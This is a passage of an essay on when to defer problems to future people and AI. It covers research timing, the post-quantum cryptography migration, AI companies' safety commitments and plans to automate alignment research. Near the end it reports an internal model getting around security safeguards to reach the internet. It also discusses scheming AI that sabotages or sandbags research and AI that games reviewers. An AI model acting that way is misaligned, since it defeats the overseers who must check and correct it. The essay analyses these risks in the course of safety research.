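| The same, but with two years of experiments that nobody can speed up | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 |

Having a hundred times as many researchers saves four years out of twelve, while having ten researchers who work ten times as fast saves almost eleven. The formula also overstates the benefit of large teams. Ord cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book where the software manager Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone must spend more time coordinating.

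The United States had enormous resources for building the atomic bomb, but the work still had to be done in sequence. Physicists ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The first full-scale reactor for making plutonium started up in September 1944, and producing enough plutonium for a test and building a device that could use it took until July 1945. Another 100,000 workers in 1943 might have saved some months, but they could not have tested a plutonium bomb until reactors had produced the plutonium for it.

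To solve this problem, AI has to make each step faster, not just allow more work to be done at once. It will probably do both. The agents in the August alignment experiment, for example, worked in parallel, and each could complete a long series of attempts in two days. A chain of purely theoretical steps could take much less time if AI can do every one of them.

The remaining delay comes from steps that AI cannot do or speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. A single such experiment can determine how long the whole project takes. So can a step that requires a new concept, if AI is still poor at inventing them, or a step where a committee must read the results and approve the next stage.

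Of the factors he considered, Ord was least certain about serial depth. He thought it obvious that people shouldn't save all their research for the last possible year, but he didn't know how early they had to start. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. He also couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

A two-year head start made little difference in 2014, when Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be decades away. Two years is a much larger share of the time left for people who think transformative AI could arrive in three. For them, serial depth can be a good reason to start a particular piece of research now, if they can identify the steps and which will be slow rather than relying on a general feeling that the problem is deep.

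### Agreements that are possible only before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe deals that people can make only before they know who will end up with power. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins a race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both might agree in advance because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

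The average share is 20% either way, so a country that prefers the guarantee must be averse to risk. If it values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that four times as much is only twice as good, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. A guaranteed 4% would be as good to the country as the gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

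Most people are more averse to risk than this with their own wealth. On economists' usual scale of risk aversion, a square-root valuation scores 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people usually score above 1 and that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. But the people who lead a race to superintelligence may not be typical. Someone who wants to spread an ideology to as many star systems as possible might value the last galaxy as much as the first, and so have no preference between the two options. Someone who regards anything less than total victory as failure would take the gamble.

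A deal also depends on how each side rates its chances of winning. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 70% chance and China puts its own chance at 50%. If neither is averse to risk, they will demand at least 70% and 50% of the total, and no division can satisfy both. If each instead valued a share of the total at its square root, they would settle for 49% and 25%, leaving about a quarter to bargain over. A deal is easier still if a race would destroy much of what they are competing for. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a smaller share of a very rich world could be more than either side should expect to get by competing.

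The opportunity shrinks as one side pulls ahead. With the same square-root valuation, the leader's terms would change as follows.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest guaranteed share it would accept | Most it would leave for its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Something similar can happen inside a country. Almost everybody in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions and more means of doing so.

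All of this assumes that the winner keeps its promise, although nobody may be strong enough to punish it if it doesn't. If the country in the first example has to give up its own attempt in return for a promised 20%, it should agree only if it thinks the winner is more than 45% likely to keep its promise. A country that is not averse to risk would need to be certain that the winner will.

AI may eventually make such promises easier to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably restrict their automated armies to respect a treaty, or build a third-party system to enforce it. But these tools need advanced AI, so they may arrive when the race is nearly over and the leader has the least reason to accept them. Countries that want a deal might have to agree on its terms early, promise to install the enforcement later, and rely on ordinary diplomatic and economic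 pressure in between. This is the weakest part of the proposal, and better tools in ten years will not help if one side has already won.

### Choices that nobody can reverse

Economists have studied when a decision is worth postponing to learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness area when nobody knows how much people will come to value it and nobody could restore it afterwards.

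For example, a dam might be worth 100 if the government builds it today and 90 if it builds it in ten years. The valley it would flood is worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, so its average value is 90. If the government had to make a final decision today, it should build the dam, since 100 is more than 90. But if it will learn the valley's true value in ten years, it can wait, then build the dam if the valley is worth 40 and keep the valley if it is worth 140. The average result of waiting is (90 + 140)/2, or 115, so waiting is better than building today for 100.

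Without the new information, waiting would be worth only 90. Economists call the extra 25 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Unlike the preference for a guaranteed 20%, it doesn't depend on disliking risk, but it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a real prospect of learning something. If nobody will study the valley in the next ten years, the government gains nothing by waiting.

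This argument supports delaying the dam, but not delaying work on the problem. If a construction company is about to start, anyone who wants to keep the choice open has to act now. Probes to other stars are an extreme case, because a probe travelling at close to the speed of light would be practically impossible to catch later. Option value therefore favours letting later people decide how to divide star systems, and working early on a ban that stops anyone from settling the matter before they can.

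Irreversibility can also count against early measures. The OECD notes that a policy's costs may be irreversible too, and mentions investments, such as fishing fleets, that owners can't readily convert to another use. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies deciding when to invest. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their theory relates to the earlier work. A foundation that trains 500 lawyers in a branch of space law that never becomes important can't get those years of training back. A temporary ban is attractive partly because countries could lift it if it turned out to be a mistake.

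David Collingridge described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people then know too little about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. When traffic and air pollution became serious, people had already built their cities around the car.

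Ord's nearsightedness corresponds to the lack of early knowledge in Collingridge's dilemma. The dilemma also includes a loss of control over time, which can reverse the advice to wait. Suppose the chance that regulators know which rule they need rises from 20% to 60% to 95% over three decades, while the chance that they can still get it adopted falls from 90% to 50% to 5%. If these are independent, their chance of adopting the right rule is 18% in the first decade, 30% in the second and about 5% in the third. They should wait for some evidence, but waiting until they are nearly sure gives them a lower chance of success than guessing in the first decade.

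The speed at which control declines varies widely. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Governments dealt much faster with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemists identified the danger in 1974, and countries signed a treaty to limit CFCs in 1987. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. This takes much less foresight than choosing the right policy at the start, but somebody has to do it before the technology spreads.

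### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Engineers are now replacing much of the cryptography that protects the internet, a case in which several of these conditions combine. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that eavesdroppers can't work out. They also use digital signatures, which prove that a message or piece of software comes from the right source. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the most common versions of both, though nobody has yet built one large enough.

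Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations have to replace this cryptography before such a computer exists, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time. His rule, known as Mosca's inequality, uses three quantities:

- x is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years the replacement will take.
- z is the number of years until somebody can break the present cipher.

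Suppose the data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cipher will take y years, and the current cipher will break in z years. If x + y > z, it is already too late to protect all of the data. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once the cipher breaks. A message sent just before the replacement is finished must stay secret until x + y years from now, which is after the cipher breaks.

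For a hospital that must keep its records secret for ten years, x is 10. If replacing the cipher takes seven years and attackers can break it in 15, the sum is 17, and the hospital has started two years too late. Messages it sends in the last two years of the replacement will be less than ten years old when attackers become able to read them.

Now suppose that AI tools will arrive in three years and can do the whole job in two. A hospital that waits for them will finish in year five, just in time. One that starts today will have done three sevenths of the work by the time the tools arrive, and will finish a little after year four. Waiting is better only if the early work is very expensive or has to be thrown away.

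The same progress in AI might also bring the break forward from year 15 to year eight. Messages that the hospital sends today would then be readable before they are ten years old, even if it replaces everything tomorrow, because later tools can't protect messages that attackers have already copied. The hospital should still hurry, because every month it saves protects a month of new messages.

Digital signatures usually allow more time. Somebody who breaks a signature scheme in 2035 can forge a software update then, but gains little from having copied old updates. For most signatures x is therefore close to zero, and organisations only have to finish replacing them before the scheme is broken. That may be one reason the US government has set a later deadline for signatures than for keys. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order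 from June, requires federal agencies to protect their most important systems with new methods for agreeing keys by the end of 2030, and with new signatures by the end of 2031.

The replacements took years to develop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for candidates in 2016 and finalised its first post-quantum standards in 2024, as Encryption Consulting's *Mapping Mosca's Theorem to Your Unique Q-Day Risk Timeline* also notes. In between, researchers tried to break the candidates. One of them, SIKE, survived until 2022, when two mathematicians broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. These steps had to happen in order, because nobody could attack a design before it existed, and confidence in the surviving designs grew only as attempts to break them failed.

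The standards soon became useful against a threat their designers had not been preparing for. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

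If cryptographers had waited until quantum computers were close, expecting later mathematicians to have better tools, there might be no tested replacement today. Their early work turned out to help against a different danger from the one it was aimed at. Ord mostly considers the opposite surprise, in which the work proves less useful than people had hoped.

Nobody can put a reliable value on z. Encryption Consulting reports that the more aggressive forecasts put the arrival of a suitable quantum computer around 2030. An attacker who finds a mathematical shortcut might not need a quantum computer, and would have good reason to keep the discovery secret. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that the public may not learn of the necessary advances until it is too late. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the government, but they also point out that laboratories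 outside the United States are doing research.

This is why officials can say there is no emergency and still tell people to hurry. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, a story for the news site The Record, that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, and said adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. It also warned that equipment bought without the new protection could stay vulnerable for years and be expensive to replace.

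Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own cryptography several years from now, but have moved the deadline to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. If they succeed, the migration will have taken much less time than their original schedules implied, and those schedules were long partly because the work was a lower priority. Treaties and institutions may also take less time than they seem to need, once people are frightened enough. But Anthropic and OpenAI are rich and have many expert engineers. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment may have to wait for its suppliers, however frightened its managers are.

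Finishing earlier has a definite value even if nobody knows z. If a company sends a ten-year secret with the old cryptography in June 2027, the secret is safe only if the cipher lasts until June 2037. If a federal agency sends a ten-year secret the same way at the end of 2030, the cipher has to last until the end of 2040. For a 25-year secret, the dates are June 2052 and the end of 2055.

The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Further work by Anthropic, published shortly before the government's warning, lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main standard for agreeing keys. Matishak and Martin report that those results do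 not affect today's systems in practice.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers are still choosing and installing the replacements. They can easily drop a weak candidate now, but in 2040 they might have to remove it from billions of devices. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency also wants systems that let engineers swap one algorithm for another easily, which is close to what Collingridge advised. An organisation with such systems can leave the choice of the next algorithm to later cryptographers, but it has to build them before an algorithm needs replacing.

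## Will the later actors do the work?

Later people can have the time and tools to deal with a problem and still not work on it. An AI company whose systems can do research will be able to use them on almost anything. The company gains customers and stays ahead of its competitors if it uses them to improve its next model, but it gains nothing from having them work out who may mine the asteroids, however much the answer is worth to everyone else.

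### What AI companies plan to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will use AI for more and more of their safety work as it improves. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, discussed this plan with 80,000 Hours in February 2026. She imagines people learning that AI now does most AI research, and that perhaps a year remains before it becomes vastly more capable than they are. They would then move as much AI labour as they could from improving AI to protecting society from it. That labour would go to alignment, fixing software flaws before attackers find them, preparing for new diseases and helping rival groups reach agreements.

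Cotra is fairly optimistic about this approach if the period lasts at least six months and people notice when it starts. If it fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that the companies never moved much labour to safety work. They have not said what fraction of their AI or human labour would go to safety. She gives the example of a company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very able people, of whom only 100 work on safety. That might be more safety researchers than the company had before, but the other 99,900 would be changing the systems those 100 were trying to make safe.

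A company that moved half of its AI labour to safety would risk falling behind one that didn't. All the companies might prefer that everyone moved half, but each has a reason not to, whatever the others do. Cotra expects that a contract between them to divide their computing power this way would raise antitrust problems. A government could impose the division, but its inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research, and she doubts that regulators have the technical depth. Even experts would find some cases hard to classify. Learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and also helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

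She would rather companies raise the share gradually, because large corporations rarely manage sudden changes. She would also like them to report it as they go, so that outsiders can check whether they are following the plan. If a company's share stays at 2% for two years, nobody should count on it reaching 50% in the third.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capability leaders. This is good evidence that a leading company will redirect people under competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence that a company will redirect AI labour, which will be far more plentiful and more valuable to the company in other uses.

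### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to this, and instead drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

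OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly criticised the company's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule.

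Even a company that kept such a promise might use little of its computing power for safety, because the 20% applied to a fixed amount. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples its use each year. Over four years it uses 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700, or 4,000 units. The promised 20 units are 0.5% of that total. People who want to rely on a company's commitment should therefore ask for a share of the computing power it is using at the time, and for an outsider who can check.

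Companies can also weaken a promise by signing a later agreement. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes an account in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, made keeping this clause his main demand before a deal with Microsoft. According to the account, he later found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

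### Problems other than alignment

AI companies have a business reason to do some alignment work, since customers want AI that follows their instructions. Michael Dickens argued in early 2026 that the companies are ignoring most of the other major problems that advanced AI could cause, and almost certainly won't solve them on their present course. His examples included permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and animals, people's gradual loss of influence, and serious moral mistakes. He made a partial exception for Anthropic, whose efforts he considered weak.

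There is some evidence against him. He also lists misuse, but Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to detect misuse, even though the pause costs it sales. The company has also set up an institute to study wider questions about AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he wanted Anthropic to get ahead of "the next big question". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses job losses and the balance of power between the state and society. In April 2026 OpenAI published policy recommendations that cover the possibility of governments using AI to undermine democracy.

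So "ignoring" is too strong for several of these problems. But policy papers cost very little compared with training a model, and they mostly cover matters that voters and regulators already ask about. An AI company will lose few customers by having no view on wild animals or distant galaxies. Dickens's claim is most convincing for problems whose victims cannot complain or do not exist yet.

Governments, universities and charities might work on the problems that companies neglect. They would need AI labour too, and they would have to get it in time.

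### Can anyone be more than 90% sure?

Ord doubts that people can often be more than 90% sure of getting ample AI analysis in time. One reason is that outsiders lack access to the best AI. Another is that AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual and philosophical work. People might also need the analysis earlier than they expect, because new ideas take time to spread. If governments negotiate a space treaty in 2032, an argument that first appears in 2031 may not reach the delegates, let alone voters.

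Cotton-Barratt expects strong demand to overcome much of this. He considers tools for strategic thinking an obvious thing to build, and notes that present or near-term AI could already power some of them. He thinks enough people will want them for the work to be well under way before AI has most of its radical effects. He is confident that people will do useful work once it is so easy that it would be surprising if nobody did, which is somewhat later than when it first becomes possible. He would commit only part of the available effort on this basis.

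A small calculation shows where they differ. Suppose four things have to go right:

- Outsiders can use the best AI.
- The AI is good at this kind of question.
- The results come early enough to spread.
- Somebody chooses to do the work.

If each of the four has a 95% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 81%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need a chance of more than 97%. But if they tend to succeed or fail together, the overall chance could be close to 95%. Cotton-Barratt starts from a world in which AI's abilities improve broadly and help arrives on time, then considers exceptions. Ord gives more weight to worlds in which one of the four fails while the others succeed. That seems the safer assumption while AI's abilities remain as uneven as they are now.

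Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best models to itself, or might charge more than outsiders can pay because it would rather use the chips for its own research. She expects wider access early in an intelligence explosion, with the leading companies about a month apart and keen to sell, but she is very uncertain about what follows. A foundation could protect itself against high prices by buying shares in chip makers. It could also buy chips and rent them out until it needs them, though it would still have to persuade a company to let it run the latest models on them.

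A foundation with access might still be too slow. At Open Philanthropy, a grant usually began with a fairly junior employee and then passed through two to four layers of approval. Cotra said that spending a billion dollars on AI labour might need a different process, but that she did not know what it would look like. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, could imagine hesitating for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Governments have similar problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use of advanced AI before they need it urgently.

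### Why each period has a reason to defer again

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author accept that waiting will keep bringing more and better AI labour, even deep into an intelligence explosion. People in 2031 will therefore have the same reason to defer a problem as people in 2026, and if everyone acts on it, nobody ever does the work. The philosopher John Pollock described a similar trap in 1983. An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. It is always better to wait another day, so she never drinks it.

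People who compare only this year with next year can still put the work off indefinitely. In the earlier example, where value grows 30% a year and the opportunity has a 10% chance of closing each year, waiting another year always looks better than acting now. After 20 years, there is only a 12% chance that the opportunity is still open.

The value of the work cannot keep growing like this, because no tool can raise the chance of solving a problem above 100%. The table shows an invented case with the same 10% yearly chance of closure, but in which better tools help a lot at first and less later.

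| Years of waiting | Chance of success if still in time | Chance of still being in time | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 2 | 65% | 81% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 66% | 52% |
| 5 | 83% | 59% | 49% |

In this example, people should start after three years. However fast the tools improve, if the yearly chance of closure is 10%, nobody should wait another year once the work has a 90% chance of success, because even perfect tools next year could not raise the overall chance above 90%. If the yearly chance of closure is 30%, that threshold falls to 70%.

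People can skew such estimates to suit themselves, and someone who would rather do something else can always say that a better model is coming soon. It is safer to set both an event that would prompt the work and a latest starting date. The researcher who postpones work on rules for space could return to it in January 2030 even if treaty talks have not begun. She should also arrange for someone else to hold her to that date.

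The order in which companies build AI models sets a deadline for alignment work. Cotra describes a chain in which each generation of AI helps people control and align the next. People cannot leave a new model to make itself safe, because they would have to trust it before anyone had made it safe. This leaves open whether they can trust even the first AI systems in the chain. Space law has no comparable deadline, so people can postpone work on it many times without noticing that postponing has become a habit.

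### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Later people will probably be richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *Life and Growth* (2016) that this will lead them to do more about risk. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have, so it makes sense for them to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Under some assumptions, Jones finds that a society should even accept slower growth in consumption in exchange for more safety. Health spending fits this pattern, having risen in the United States from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17%.

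For example, let c be a person's yearly consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and suppose that a year of life at that level is worth 5 − 1/c. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 1/c². The share of her consumption that she would give up to remove a small risk of death is roughly:

risk × (5c − 1)

To remove a 1% risk, she would pay about 4% of her consumption at her current wealth and about 9% if she were twice as rich. This increase depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a year of life is worth 4 + ln(c) instead, where ln is the natural logarithm, doubling her consumption raises the share she would pay only from 4% to 4.7%.

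The wealth still has to come before the danger. At 2% growth a year, incomes take 35 years to double. In five years they rise by about 10%, which lifts the share in the first version of the example from 4% to 4.5%. AI could make growth much faster, but then the wealth and the danger would arrive together. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner extended Jones's model to dangers that growth itself creates. He found that the risk can rise for a time before society becomes rich enough to reduce it by spending heavily on safety, so people still have to survive the years in between.

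Jones also asks what a whole society should choose. A company that delays a model to make it safer pays most of the cost but shares the benefit with eight billion people, so it has a reason to spend too little on safety however rich it is.

### Proposals to secure more time

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make every leading American AI company bear some of this cost. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

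The proposed speed limit would bar a company from using a new frontier model to make future models more capable until 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

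A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year in which one model helps build the next, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. The rule makes little difference while each model takes months to build, but it would become a strict limit if AI cut the build time to a week or two. The wait delays the next model by less than the full waiting period, because the previous model can keep working in the meantime.

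Anthropic's rule restricts only research on capabilities, so its staff can use a new model for safety research from the first day. Two weeks is enough for some of that work, such as the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which took nine AI agents five days. But two weeks is far too short for a treaty or a slow physical experiment. A company could also obey the rule without doing any extra safety work.

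Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, so in this case the extra time led to extra work. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

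OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair unless someone other than the companies decides when a limit may move.

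Companies are more cautious about promising to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. A promise like that requires nothing of a company until the others agree, whereas even a 14-day wait puts it at a disadvantage now. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign competitors. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

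Cotra would go much further. If AI were about to go from automating AI research to vastly exceeding human ability within a year, she would want that change to take ten years or more. She would rather spread the change over that whole period than stop for ten years and then start again, because people could use each slightly better system to prepare for the next.

Extra time helps only those who can use the new systems. During Anthropic's pause on general releases, its staff may be working with models that outsiders cannot buy. A researcher elsewhere who put off work on rules for space until she had better tools would still be waiting for those tools.

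## Can the alignment of AI be left to AI?

Leaving the rules for space to later people requires capable, available AI advisers, but leaving alignment to later AI also requires that AI to be aligned already, at least well enough to do the research honestly. Diplomats can reject a bad space treaty drafted by an AI adviser. But an untrustworthy AI that designs its own successor may make one that is more capable and no more trustworthy, and people may not notice until they can no longer correct it.

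Cotra's chain, in which each generation of AI helps people align the next, therefore depends on its first generation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls the full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that takes over the research is itself alignment work, and the last that people will do. If nobody intervenes afterwards, the outcome depends on whether that AI is aligned. People can't defer this last work, but they may be able to make it much smaller than the whole alignment problem.

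### Building a researcher first

In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people should try extremely hard to do so. He thinks making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, which people might have to do fast. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) estimates that about 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. A few hundred people are unlikely to keep up once AI does most of the research that makes AI more capable.

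Carlsmith's target is an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this standard, and a weaker system might too, so building a safe researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. Even if people could align superintelligence by themselves, building the researcher first could let them finish sooner. If they couldn't, they might still manage to build the researcher and get its help with the rest.

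A helper is worth building first when the job is hard to do alone, the helper would be very useful, and building it is much easier than doing the job. Carlsmith gives folding laundry as a counterexample, since it takes far less effort than inventing a machine to do it. Somebody could reject his plan by arguing that nearly all the difficulty of aligning superintelligence lies in aligning an AI that can do top-level research. Carlsmith doubts this, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

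He also distinguishes automating the research from handing it over. People could let AI do nearly all the work while they review the results and step in when they see a problem. They have handed the research over only when they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping it sound and safe. A company can therefore remain responsible for the research for years after AI starts doing most of it.

### Three ways to fail

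The plan fails if people can't tell good alignment research from bad. An AI might tell reviewers what they already believe, earn good marks without doing the work, or produce something nobody knows how to judge. Carlsmith compares the reviewers to a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of human research also rely on knowing that the author was probably trying to get it right, so they may need stricter checks for a paper by an AI that looks just as good.

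It also fails if the AI is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Such an AI might put errors into its research or hold back its best ideas. Good reviewers might find the errors, but even if they correctly judge a paper to be mediocre, they can't tell whether the AI could have done better.

Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing models were very unlikely to be scheming. He found it plausible that the first AI able to do top-level research wouldn't scheme either, particularly if it came soon and resembled those models. If it did scheme, people might be able to detect and correct this. If they couldn't, he thought they should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. Models' recent attacks on real computer systems make his estimate look less reliable, although they don't show that any model has a long-term plan.

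Even a trustworthy AI researcher can arrive too late or get too few chips. OpenAI's failure to provide computing power it had promised shows that the second could happen. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to them. He therefore wants companies to hold back on capabilities even if alignment research can be automated.

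### From research people can check to research they can't

Whether people can judge AI's work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds, and alignment includes all of them.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | They see whether the number has improved | Making a model give in less often to users' mistaken beliefs |
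| Ordinary science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence about a new model justifies using it |

Whether research counts as conceptual in this sense depends on how people have to judge it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so Carlsmith would class it as ordinary science. By contrast, nobody can yet run an experiment to test whether a proposed strategy for aligning superintelligence would work.

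People have a poor record of settling disputes about alignment. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. By Yudkowsky's account, both men were honest, and people still couldn't work out who was right. If a proposal came from an AI, people might also have to judge whether the AI was being honest.

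Carlsmith's solution is to automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. The agents that reduced ten alignment failures in August 2026 are an early version of the first step, though their targets were numbers that people had chosen. In the second step, AI would run huge numbers of experiments on methods for checking research, using questions whose answers somebody already knows:

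- Developers could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If a method of checking the AI's work lets them succeed, it can help people judge research they could not have done themselves.
- Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers notice.
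- An AI trained only on information up to a certain date could forecast later events that have already happened.
- Researchers could train an AI on easy problems and see how well it does on harder ones that they can still mark. The result would be evidence about how it will do on problems that are too hard for them to mark.

They could also study the AI's internal workings for signs of whether it is trying to give a correct answer. Finally, people would take the methods that worked and apply them to conceptual research by AI.

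This plan can look circular, because people seem to need conceptual research to build an AI that does conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that nobody has to make much progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics. That is a good answer about ability, but people also have to decide whether to trust the AI. A method that works on string theory might not work on a question such as whether a new model would seize power if it could. Somebody has to judge how similar the two cases are, and no experiment can settle that. Carlsmith accepts that this final assessment is partly conceptual. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build an AI that is a top-level researcher, and that they won't need major advances they can't test.

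### The basin of good deference

Carlsmith left the full handover for later essays. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny published in February 2026, describes what that handover would require. The AI would do virtually all the work of building its successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of the long-run choices that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. They would therefore still decide the researcher's question about who should own distant star systems, even after handing over AI safety.

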